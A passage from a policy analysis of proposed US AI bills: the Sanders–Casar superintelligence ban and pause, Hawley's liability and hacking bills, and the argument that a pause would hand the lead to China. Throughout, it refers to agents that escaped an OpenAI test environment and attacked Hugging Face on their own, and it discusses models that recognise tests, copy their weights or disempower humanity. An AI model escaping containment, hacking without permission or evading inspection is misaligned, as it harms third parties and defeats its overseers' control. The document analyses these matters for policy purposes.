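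Casar attached most importance to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human input. He called it critical that the bill targets this, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the sponsors' release, he said the bill would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". None of the bills on testing, shutdown or audits would do that as a general rule. The words "instead of humans" are hard to apply because, according to Kokotajlo, AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, though people still direct the research. If a manager approves each experiment that an AI system proposes and carries out, a company could say that a human is developing the new model. The department would need to specify how much human involvement is enough, or companies would keep a person in the process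 mainly to satisfy the law.

### The pause and the Department of Artificial Intelligence

The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same threshold as in the European Union's AI Act. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reports. Unlike the six-month pause that Musk and others requested in 2023, it would have no fixed end date.

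The pause could be very long. The department would be cabinet-level, so the Senate would have to confirm its secretary. It would also have to hire engineers whom AI companies can pay far more, and federal agencies often take a year or more to write a major regulation. A president could prolong the pause by leaving senior posts empty, or shorten it by quickly appointing people who favoured light regulation, because rules can be clear without being strict. A board of AI experts would advise the department but could not force the secretary to write strong rules.

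After the pause, a company would need a charter, a form of federal permission, to build or sell advanced AI. Even with a charter, it would have to submit a plan to the department before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. S. 2938 does not require such approval.

Charters resemble the licences that Sam Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023, though he did not ask for a pause or a ban. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the department could also inspect powerful models and order developers to modify a dangerous one, disconnect it from the internet or disable it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the homeland security secretary overlapping powers, but the secretary could use them only after an incident.

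Sanders's office justified the pause by citing the companies' own promises. Meta had said that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The office said the bill would hold the companies to their word, but the bill is stricter than their promises because it would stop all of them whatever safeguards they had. The companies had promised to stop if they judged their own safeguards inadequate. Casar argues that leaving that judgement to the company "is not how this works in any other industry".

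### How the rules would apply to three models

Suppose that when the bill became law, a small company had already trained a model with 100 billion parameters on about 8.3 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 5 × 10^24 operations. The pause would not apply, so the company could keep developing and selling the model, but it would have to stop training if the total reached the threshold of 10^25 operations. If the later system of charters and approvals keeps the same threshold, the model's training compute alone would not bring it under that system. But the ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do, so even a small model would be illegal if it met either test. The precursor ban might also apply, since published accounts of it mention no minimum amount of compute.

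A larger company might have trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sold access to it for a year. Tom's Guide tells users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that the bill "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot". The pause applies to development, so the company could probably keep selling the model, though it would eventually need a charter to do so. It could not train the model further to make it more capable. It is less clear whether the company could retrain the model to correct a fault. If engineers found a way to trick it into explaining how to make a poison, the best repair might involve more training, which a strict reading of the pause would forbid. A sensible law would exempt such repairs, with some check that companies did not also use them to make their models more capable. The precursor ban is the bigger threat to this product, because a model that could help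 with biological weapons would have to lose that ability even if customers already relied on it.

The third model also took 3 × 10^25 operations, but its developer finished it last month and has not released it. The developer has to stop improving it and cannot put it on sale until the department has opened and written its rules, the company has a charter and the model has approval. The department also requires a plan before development begins. No developer can meet that requirement for a model that already exists, so the department would need a special procedure for models that were begun but not yet released. If the model were still in training, the company would have to stop and might lose some of the money it had spent.

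S. 2938 would still let the developer use the finished model inside the company, and would bar only outside access. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, it would depend on the use. Asking the model to summarise meetings would not count as development, but asking thousands of copies to design the next model would, and the pause would forbid that if the new model were large enough. This is also what Casar meant by AI developing AI instead of humans. Safety testing is a less clear case. A pause that allowed it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test, but a pause that forbade it would stop researchers from studying the most dangerous models, which is what Amodei thinks extra time is for.

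### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Tom's Guide, this penalty would apply to certain decision-makers in companies and to individuals outside them who recklessly violate the bill, so it does not seem to cover ordinary engineers. The ban covers acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it, so a person could commit an offence by buying a banned model or sharing one online.

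Criminal penalties make vague definitions a more serious problem. Due process under the US Constitution requires a criminal law to be clear enough that people of ordinary intelligence can tell what it forbids, and courts can strike down a law that isn't. A chief executive could reasonably ask which domains count, how many of them make up "most", and whether the human in the comparison is a typical adult or a Nobel laureate, and prosecutors might answer differently for the same model.

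The requirement of recklessness partly addresses the concern about vagueness. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and courts tolerate more vagueness when prosecutors have to prove a guilty state of mind. An executive would have a strong defence if a model improved far more than anyone had predicted, but a weak one if testers had reported before the training run that the model would probably surpass people in most fields. Executives might therefore order fewer tests to avoid learning of the risk. The department's monitoring would reduce that temptation by ensuring that someone else ran the tests.

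The plans companies submit before development would help too, because a developer could learn the department's view before committing a crime. The department could also publish a list of domains, choose tests for each and set the human scores to beat. That would replace most of the vagueness with numbers, but officials would still be deciding what the crime was. Congress would do better to put at least the standard of comparison in the statute. The sponsors compare their penalties to nuclear weapons laws, but those laws are easier to apply because inspectors can identify weapons material by physical measurement.

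Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk defines this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes a possibly milder penalty, the loss of authorisation to operate, along with forfeiture of the intellectual property and assets involved in a violation. Under that version, a company like Google could lose its permission to build advanced AI but still run its search engine and email. Dissolving it would punish hundreds of millions of users and many uninvolved employees, so a prosecutor might hesitate to ask for that. Forfeiture is a more believable threat. A company has little reason to build a model that it expects to lose, perhaps along with the data centre used to train it.

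Either punishment would be far harsher than S. 2938's minimum fine of $1 million a day. But like liability, it could only deter a company and could not undo a loss of control.

### Is 10^25 the right line?

Defining dangerous AI by a compute threshold would include some models that aren't dangerous and miss some that are. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 operations. A developer who used the methods of that time to build an equally capable model would fall under the pause, though few people now consider such a model a threat to humanity. A company with better methods might build a much more capable model with 9 × 10^24 operations and avoid the pause. One such method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large model's answers so that the small model acquires many of the same abilities using little compute.

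The threshold also doesn't account for what happens after training. A company can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together, and neither adds to the training compute. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, and what they achieved depended on their number and coordination as well as on the training of each one.

These faults matter less here than they would in a law that relied on compute alone. The bill uses the compute threshold only for the pause, and defines superintelligence and its precursors by ability. Using both is reasonable, because the pause gives early warning before there is a model to test, and the two bans cover systems that the threshold misses. But the pause would also apply to models that are large but lack those abilities, and for them a temporary rule could do lasting harm if the department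 took years to open.

S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. The Sanders–Casar bill's lower threshold makes it harder to keep a dangerous model just below the limit, but it also covers more companies, some of which lack the lawyers or the money to wait. Congress could have addressed both problems by letting the department exempt large models that perform poorly and add small ones that perform well.

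### Could the department enforce it?

The department could enforce the pause most easily against the companies that matter most now. Training a model far above 10^25 operations takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and few firms have that many. Officials could compare a data centre's electricity use and chip purchases with what its owner reported. They could also question employees, many of whom already worry about the technology and might come forward.

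Enforcing a capability ban would require much closer inspection. The sponsors want the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which presumably includes training, when a model's abilities are still growing. Inspectors would have to test partly trained models often enough to notice an ability before it became dangerous. They could still miss it, because abilities may appear suddenly and a model may recognise the tests. A missed warning could mean that someone had already built the forbidden system, whereas under S. 2938 it would leave Congress badly informed.

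The clause on supervising the destruction of a superintelligence would be the least dependable part of the bill. A system that met the power test could by definition plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, so officials could hardly count on being able to delete it. It might also have copied its weights elsewhere. The clause makes more sense for systems that meet only the intelligence test, and for stopped projects whose files somebody might later steal. To prevent the worst outcome, the department would have to act much earlier, through the pause, the precursor ban and its control over new training runs.

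Smaller groups would also be a problem for enforcement. As methods improve, a group with modest resources may be able to do what only a few companies can do today, and published model weights would give it a head start. The threat of prison can deter such a group only if the authorities can find it. A permanent ban would have to keep working even as enforcement got harder.

American law also has limited reach abroad. The bill would require the AI department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence, and would make it national policy to use export controls and coordination with allies for the same purpose. The domestic pause and ban would apply even without an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to this, mainly because they expect China to continue. Sanders replied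 that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite his hostility to communism.

Enforcement would also depend on the president, who would appoint the people who decide what counts as superintelligence. On 22 September, the day before the bill was introduced, Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, he also ordered federal documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", apparently unaware that the term already had a meaning. Casar answered that experts were warning of countless deaths while Trump wanted to encourage the technology.

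### Who supports the bill?

The bill had no visible Republican backing when it was introduced. The sponsors' release named only Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Democrat, as supporters in Congress. The Associated Press's account, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times), added no others. The sponsors do have some influence among Democrats. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives saw the ban as a top priority for Congress and for possible presidential candidates. Sanders wanted candidates to start talking about the ban immediately.

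Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and the Associated Press quoted two of their statements. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. He said he was not speaking for his employer.

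Their support is notable because the bill could shut down projects at their own companies. But it gives Congress little evidence of what others at those companies think. The 1,200 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July had asked only for help developing the tools to slow down. Scholz also praised a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a shorter time than the bill's ban is meant to last. Someone with his view might prefer a ban that Congress had to renew every ten years, or one that could be lifted under conditions like those in the Statement on Superintelligence.

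Not everyone who fears superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable agreement to end what he called reckless competition. He evidently accepts that governments should restrain the race but has reservations about how the bill would do it, although his statement did not say which parts went too far.

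Ro Khanna, a California Democrat and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, is planning a separate bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. When Sanders and Casar introduced theirs, Roll Call quoted him calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would regulate how countries build AI but would not have to ban superintelligence. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, has his own AI framework. It has no legal force, and he cannot introduce it as a bill himself until he takes his seat in January 2027.

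The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Sanders and Casar will then have to reintroduce it. They could use the new version to specify which humans a machine must surpass before building it becomes a crime.

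## Do conservative critics of AI companies want superintelligence stopped?

Mostly they do not. The Republicans in Congress who are hardest on AI companies want to inspect them, let people sue them and leave states free to regulate them. No Republican publicly backed the Sanders–Casar ban when its sponsors introduced it.

Conservative critics of AI companies object that AI gives more power to companies that already have too much, that it threatens workers and children, that Washington might stop states from protecting their own citizens, that replacing human beings is morally or religiously wrong, and, more recently, that people could lose control of the technology. Only the last two are reasons to oppose superintelligence itself. A member of Congress who worries mainly about children and chatbots might be content to let companies build it.

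### Hawley's speech against transhumanism

Josh Hawley gave the fullest version of this case on 4 September 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome natural human limits, including death. He traced the idea to the eugenicist Julian Huxley, who promoted it in 1957, and claimed that it now drives the race for AI, AGI and "super-intelligence". "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," he said, in a passage reprinted in his office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025).

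Hawley's objection was partly religious. People are "creatures, not deities", and he thinks their frailty is part of their dignity. From this he concluded that a movement that despises the body must also despise farmers, assembly-line workers and builders, who earn their living with their bodies. *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025) reports his claim that transhumanists want to replace what is common, "which means replacing common people". Many people who build AI would deny holding any such philosophy, but Hawley argued that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", because of what it does to jobs and power.

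He mentioned the jobs of 3.5 million truck drivers and one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He said every recent innovation from the technology companies had moved power "from us to them". He also attacked Meta for approving chatbots that could have "sensual" conversations with children.

Despite that opening, Hawley did not call for superintelligence to be stopped. He wanted the government to inspect all frontier AI systems, companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and people to have property rights in their data. He also wanted Congress to repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. He called the future he feared "only one possible future" and said AI could serve working people instead.

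Senator Hawley did want to prohibit some uses of AI. He said only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. The GUARD Act, his bill on chatbots, would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). So he does not oppose bans in general, but these restrictions would make very capable AI less profitable without making it illegal to build.

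Josh Hawley's 2025 speech did not mention loss of control, but S. 2938, the testing bill he introduced with Richard Blumenthal 25 days later, did. He has continued to raise his complaints about companies and workers. In June 2026 he told a closed convention of the Teamsters union that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

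### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on AI for ten years. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed with him on a five-year version, then withdrew her support and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

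The amendment settled who may regulate AI and placed no limit on any developer, though campaigners sometimes treat this vote as proof that the Senate is ready to restrain AI. A senator could support it for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians. Hawley said in his September speech that the moratorium could have thrown out state laws on pornography and children's safety online, and he accused its conservative supporters of betraying federalism "in the name of Big Tech".

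The margin also exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear that he had lost. If 99 senators had wanted to restrict frontier AI, Hawley and Blumenthal should have easily found co-sponsors for S. 2938, a fairly mild bill, but six months after its introduction they had found only Blackburn. The vote does show that senators of both parties dislike giving AI companies relief from state law when Congress has put nothing in its place.

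### Blackburn, Greene, Luna and Moran

Blackburn has moved further than most of her party towards fearing a loss of control over AI. In September 2026, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026) opened with reports that AI could become so powerful "that it escapes human control". It described the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic before turning to child abuse images, copyright and data centres' water use. Blackburn supported bipartisan Senate negotiations on a bill about catastrophic risks.

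She proposes testing and liability. Besides co-sponsoring S. 2938, she released a draft of the Trump America AI Act, nearly 300 pages long, in March 2026. It would give developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm and make them liable if they failed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. It would override some state rules on AI but let states pass more protective ones. That is consistent with her vote in 2025, when the federal government was offering states nothing in exchange for overriding their rules.

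In the same article, Blackburn praised AI's "transformative benefits" and argued that "light-touch rules", including a federal privacy standard, would have given the country a foundation to deal with many of the new threats. A privacy standard might have limited the data companies train on, but it would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment. Neither the article nor her draft supports a ban or a pause.

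Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed the moratorium on state AI laws on states' rights grounds. She voted for the House budget bill in May 2025, then admitted on X in June that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted against it if she had. She argued that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years, so it was dangerous to restrict the states. The same uncertainty could justify much stronger measures, such as slowing AI development, but her demand was that Georgia and other states keep their power to pass laws. She left the House in January 2026, months before the Hugging Face breach.

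Anna Paulina Luna thought AI urgent enough to request a special session on it, but that request does not commit her to a ban, a pause or any other policy. Nathaniel Moran's position is clearer because he co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. He supports emergency shutdowns after serious incidents, but he also thinks AI should keep advancing.

### Hawley and OpenAI in September 2026

When Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI on 10 September, he asked about the Hugging Face breach and about "other incidents of AI models going rogue", Scripps News reported. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had already investigated the breach extensively and published a detailed report. The reply did not say how many other incidents there had been, which Hawley also wanted to know, and outsiders had studied only one incident.

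The breach did not convince him that AI endangered humanity, and at his hearing on 30 September he said he did not know whether it was an existential threat. According to MeriTalk, he wanted Congress to discuss how to hold companies accountable, and complained of "talk about the end of the world" from people who would not accept any blame. He suspects that executives who warn of catastrophe are presenting their own product as something outside anyone's control or responsibility.

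Hawley's suspicion of AI executives' extinction warnings is reasonable, but he applies it unevenly. In 2025 he treated the same executives' predictions of mass unemployment as an admission, because "that's what the tech titans openly tell us". Either prediction might be honest, but it might also help sell the technology by making it sound powerful. If he accepts their word about jobs, he needs a reason to discount it about extinction. The warnings also come from people without products to sell, such as Jacob Coxon, who gave up his equity when he resigned.

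Hawley's distrust also led him to reject the industry's main proposal for slowing down. Some executives want an exemption from antitrust law, because an agreement between rivals to delay their next models might otherwise be illegal. "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations," Hawley said at the hearing. "No to them colluding any further."

He has some grounds for this. Companies that are allowed to agree on how fast to develop AI can also agree to hold back a newcomer or keep prices high. The companies are also trying to influence the regulations. Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill, which would let the government block a model only if a federal judge approved and the risks exceeded a high threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

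But without the exemption, a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not. Congress could solve this by passing a law that sets the same limit for every company, which would not require trusting them. The companies would not need an antitrust exemption, because obeying a law is not collusion. Someone with Hawley's view of the industry could favour that solution, but Hawley proposed liability instead.

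### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, the day after the hearing. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to the people and companies behind AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives the main terms.

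| Who | Liable for |
|---|---|
| Operator, who runs the agent | Knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
| Developer, who builds the agent | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, having known or had reason to know that the agent could hack |

Recklessness is a state of mind, so it is strange to ask whether an AI agent was reckless. Hawley's own description makes more sense. He wrote in the Washington Post two days earlier that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

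Suppose a freight company buys an agent to find cheap shipping rates. The agent finds a password that a competitor left exposed, logs in to copy the competitor's prices and crashes the competitor's server. The freight company's staff were probably reckless if they had ignored earlier warnings that the agent used other people's passwords, but probably not if this was the first sign of trouble. The developer's position depends on what it knew. Frontier developers test their models' hacking skills and often publish the results, so prosecutors could easily show that a developer knew about those skills. They would then argue with the developer over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

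In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI both developed and operated the agents. It knew they could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. OpenAI would say that the isolated test environment was its safeguard, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough for agents whose usual restrictions had been reduced.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is already illegal. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, agrees with Paul Ohm that the need to prove intent limits the hacking laws. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), reads the current act more broadly. It notes that the act already has a recklessness clause, and thinks a company might be breaking the act if it disables safeguards while leaving an agent connected to outside networks.

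The clause's wording favours the narrower reading. A defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and then recklessly caused damage, and nobody suggests that OpenAI's staff meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubted that a criminal case over the attack would succeed, according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). Victims can already sue under the act for losses of $5,000 or more, but the act excludes claims about negligently designed software. Hawley and Murphy's bill would have to override that exclusion to make developers pay for poor safeguards.

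Krishnan said Hawley was seeking strict liability, which Ohm had recommended. The announced bill is milder because it requires proof of recklessness or inadequate safeguards.

A first offence of recklessly causing damage can carry up to five years in prison under the present act if the losses reach $5,000. Hawley said his bill would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said it would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". MeriTalk's account gives no new maximum sentence. Executives may be harder to imprison than Murphy implied, because a prosecutor would have to show what a particular executive knew and failed to do, and large companies divide such decisions among many people. Courts may also hesitate to imprison anyone who merely "had reason to know" of a danger, since that is close to ordinary negligence.

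Hawley and Murphy's bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers from committing hacking offences, including attempted ones. This is the closest the bill comes to stopping anything, because a court could order a company to switch off a dangerous agent before it succeeded. Companies could still develop any model, however capable, as long as their agents did not hack. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, is already asking for more under existing law. He has sued OpenAI and wants a court to bar it from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, which would be a conditional halt for one company.

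Companies are also trying to pass liability on to their customers. Dickinson Wright found that one major provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can determine whether the provider or the customer ultimately pays, but it cannot bind prosecutors or victims who never signed it.

Some conservatives entirely reject the idea of making AI developers pay for harm their agents cause. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares it to making car manufacturers pay when a robber uses one of their cars to get away. The comparison works when a criminal directs an agent, and a developer could fairly complain if it had to pay for every crime its customers planned. But no one told the agents to attack in the Hugging Face case, and an agent that attacks on its own raises questions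 about its developer.

### Can liability deter a catastrophe?

Hawley said that if companies knew they would have to pay under his bill, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models. He is probably right about ordinary breaches, because a company that expects to pay $50 million for one has a good reason to spend $10 million preventing it.

The reasoning fails when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a project that would earn it $20 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the project is bad for the public. But the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and it expects to come out $15 billion ahead. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Raising the damages a court can award does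 not help, because the company could not have paid the original amount.

An earlier bill of Hawley's addresses a smaller version of the problem. The AI LEAD Act, which he introduced in September 2025 with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue over defects. A business that only used the system could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was "available and solvent", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer had gone bankrupt, a victim could still sue the business. That would help a family injured by a faulty chatbot, but no hospital or bank could pay trillions of dollars either.

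The threat of prison might deter an executive when damages would not, because it does not depend on a company's assets. But a prosecution, like a lawsuit, needs courts that survive the disaster, and the disaster would probably kill the defendant too. If Coxon is right that people building AI carry on despite believing it could kill everyone, including themselves, the threat of a prison sentence afterwards is unlikely to change their minds.

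Liability can still reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly. The same weak monitoring that let agents into Hugging Face might one day let a more dangerous system escape, and a company that has to pay for small failures has a reason to improve its monitoring. This works only if small failures come first and the repairs also hold for stronger systems, which Daniel Kokotajlo doubts. The damages must also be large enough to matter. Compensation for the Hugging Face incident would be small because the direct harm was small, however alarming the incident was. Congress could let courts award extra damages for near misses, in proportion to what might have happened. It could also require developers to buy insurance, so that insurers inspected their safeguards in advance. Neither measure would put a realistic price on human extinction. Congress needs rules for that danger that apply before a system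 exists, and Hawley's liability bill has none.

### Hawley and Sanders on transhumanism

In October 2026 Bernie Sanders published an essay in The Atlantic that makes an argument Hawley had made in a speech a year earlier. According to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Inshe.tv, Sanders argued that the richest men in Silicon Valley hold a transhumanist ideology and are prepared to let machines replace people. He quoted the executives themselves, whereas Hawley had quoted Huxley. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Elon Musk has compared humanity to the small program that starts up a computer, and digital superintelligence to what runs afterwards. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he wanted the human race to survive.

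These quotations make Sanders's description of the people involved more persuasive than Hawley's, which relied on what a biologist wrote in 1957 and on guesses about what technologists privately believe. But a few remarks by famous men do not show what thousands of engineers want.

Both senators appeal to religion. Hawley cites Genesis and St Paul, and Sanders cites Pope Leo XIV, who warned in May against reducing people to data or cogs in a machine. They agree that a small, rich group should not decide everyone else's future. That gives them a shared reason to oppose even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly, since it would make those owners more powerful than anyone in history and leave most people unable to do any job better than a machine.

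Sanders and Hawley disagree about what Congress should do. Sanders regards AI as an existential threat and wants to pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence. Hawley says he doesn't know whether the threat is real, and prefers inspections, lawsuits and limits on how companies use AI. Sanders would give authority to a new federal department, while Hawley wants to keep the states free to act and fears that the companies will write any federal rules themselves.

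Sanders's remedy follows more directly from the argument he shares with Hawley. If the aim of building superintelligence is to replace humanity, a law against hacking does not address it, because a machine could replace people without breaking into a computer. Hawley could say that AI need not replace people and that his other proposals, such as reserving jobs for humans, address replacement directly. But Congress would have to keep those protections even when AI systems could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, and employers pressed for exceptions each year.

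## Would stopping hand the lead to China?

If the United States stopped developing more powerful AI and China continued, China would eventually take the lead. Members of both parties give this as a reason to reject a pause or a ban. The objection is strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but much weaker against a mutual halt that both countries could verify.

### The objection and who makes it

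The full argument has three premises: China will not stop, nobody could verify or enforce an agreement to stop, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk of continuing. Someone who accepts all three can believe that AI might kill everyone and still want American companies to keep building it.

Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at Hawley's hearing on 30 September 2026, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," as Liu reported. She wanted the US to keep developing AI while strengthening its safeguards. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House energy and commerce committee, told a conference on 8 October that "China's not going to stop". Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, used almost the same words against the Sanders–Casar bill.

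These are predictions about a government whose intentions are hard to read. At the hearing, Ruben Gallego asked why a country that had "severely restricted the internet and social media" would let rogue agents loose in its tightly controlled economy. In NPR's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026), the correspondent Emily Feng said Chinese planning documents show a desire to develop and apply AI as fast as possible, but that China arguably has no interest in building a model that could destroy humanity. Gallego's argument is a good reason to doubt that Beijing would be reckless, but a weaker reason to think it would stop, because a government can censor chatbots at home and still fund frontier research.

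Guthrie also said that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind, according to MeriTalk. Feng said that President Trump and his advisers similarly worry that China might promise to hold back, then break the promise and use the time to overtake the United States.

Ted Cruz has said the most about why a Chinese lead would be worse. In an episode of his podcast with Elon Musk, Musk put the chance of machines taking over within ten years at 10% to 20%. Cruz answered that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese" (transcript in PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*). Government Technology took this to mean that he thought the risk worth taking. Cruz repeated the line in a September 2026 interview, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

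His serious reasons are about values. In June 2026 he said that the winning country's values would "suffuse AI", and that Chinese AI would bring surveillance, propaganda and social control (Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026)). He conceded that technology companies had been "bad actors from almost the very beginning" but would rather deal with their excesses than with a communist government. That is a reasonable preference, since American voters and courts have some power over American companies. But it makes sense only if somebody controls the AI. American courts would have no power over a system that had escaped its American developer, and a country gains nothing by winning the race if it loses control of its own system.

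Cruz opposes shutting the industry down but supports some regulation. He told CNN that the recent warnings were "scary as hell" and that "we need substantially more regulation when it comes to AI", according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*. He was also negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar.

Some Democrats have similar concerns. Gary Peters of Michigan told the hearing that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. His concern does not rule out limits that China also accepts. Ted Lieu appeared with Guthrie on 8 October and agreed that slowing AI development was not an option. MeriTalk reports that both men stressed American competitiveness but attributes the argument about China only to Guthrie.

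Guthrie and Lieu both want a kill switch, which Lieu presented as not preventing anyone from developing models. But an order to shut down a leading American model would also delay its developer in the race. Both men evidently accept that delay once a system has gone rogue. They disagree with Greg Casar about whether the government should act before that happens.

### How far behind is China?

In the September interview, Cruz said most technology leaders thought the United States was about six months ahead of China, not a year. If the government shut down the American industry, he said, China would catch up in six months, build a large lead and leave the United States without the tools to defend itself (El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*).

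Other estimates from 2026 are similar but no better supported. In June, David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gave no number, but said China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was leading "by a lot". Cruz's figure is therefore plausible, but neither his nor Sacks's is a measurement. Cruz was passing on the opinion of unnamed executives, and Sacks was arguing against regulation. If Trump is right, a short pause would be less dangerous than Cruz fears.

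A gap in months usually means the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese one that performs about as well. This measure leaves out unreleased models and the number of chips each country has. Chips determine how many copies of a model can run at once, which can matter a great deal, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which depended on large numbers of agents. The gap also doesn't show whether China could have built its model without American ones. Casar says Chinese models currently train on American models (WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026)). If he is right, the gap measures how quickly China can follow the US, and China might progress more slowly if it had no American models to copy.

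Suppose the United States leads China by six months and halts for two years. If China keeps up its present pace, it catches up after six months and is 18 months ahead when the halt ends. If it can manage only half that pace without new American models to learn from, it catches up after a year and ends up ahead by the equivalent of six months' progress at its present pace. A six-month halt, like the one the 2023 open letter requested, would at worst erase the lead.

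The length of a pause therefore matters more than Cruz's remark suggests. The Sanders–Casar pause could easily outlast a lead of six to nine months, and the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would help safety research would also outlast it. But Cruz exaggerates the immediate danger. Companies could probably still use existing models during the pause, so the US would keep its current tools for cyber defence. Those tools would become inadequate later if Chinese models moved far ahead.

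### Would chip controls make a pause safer?

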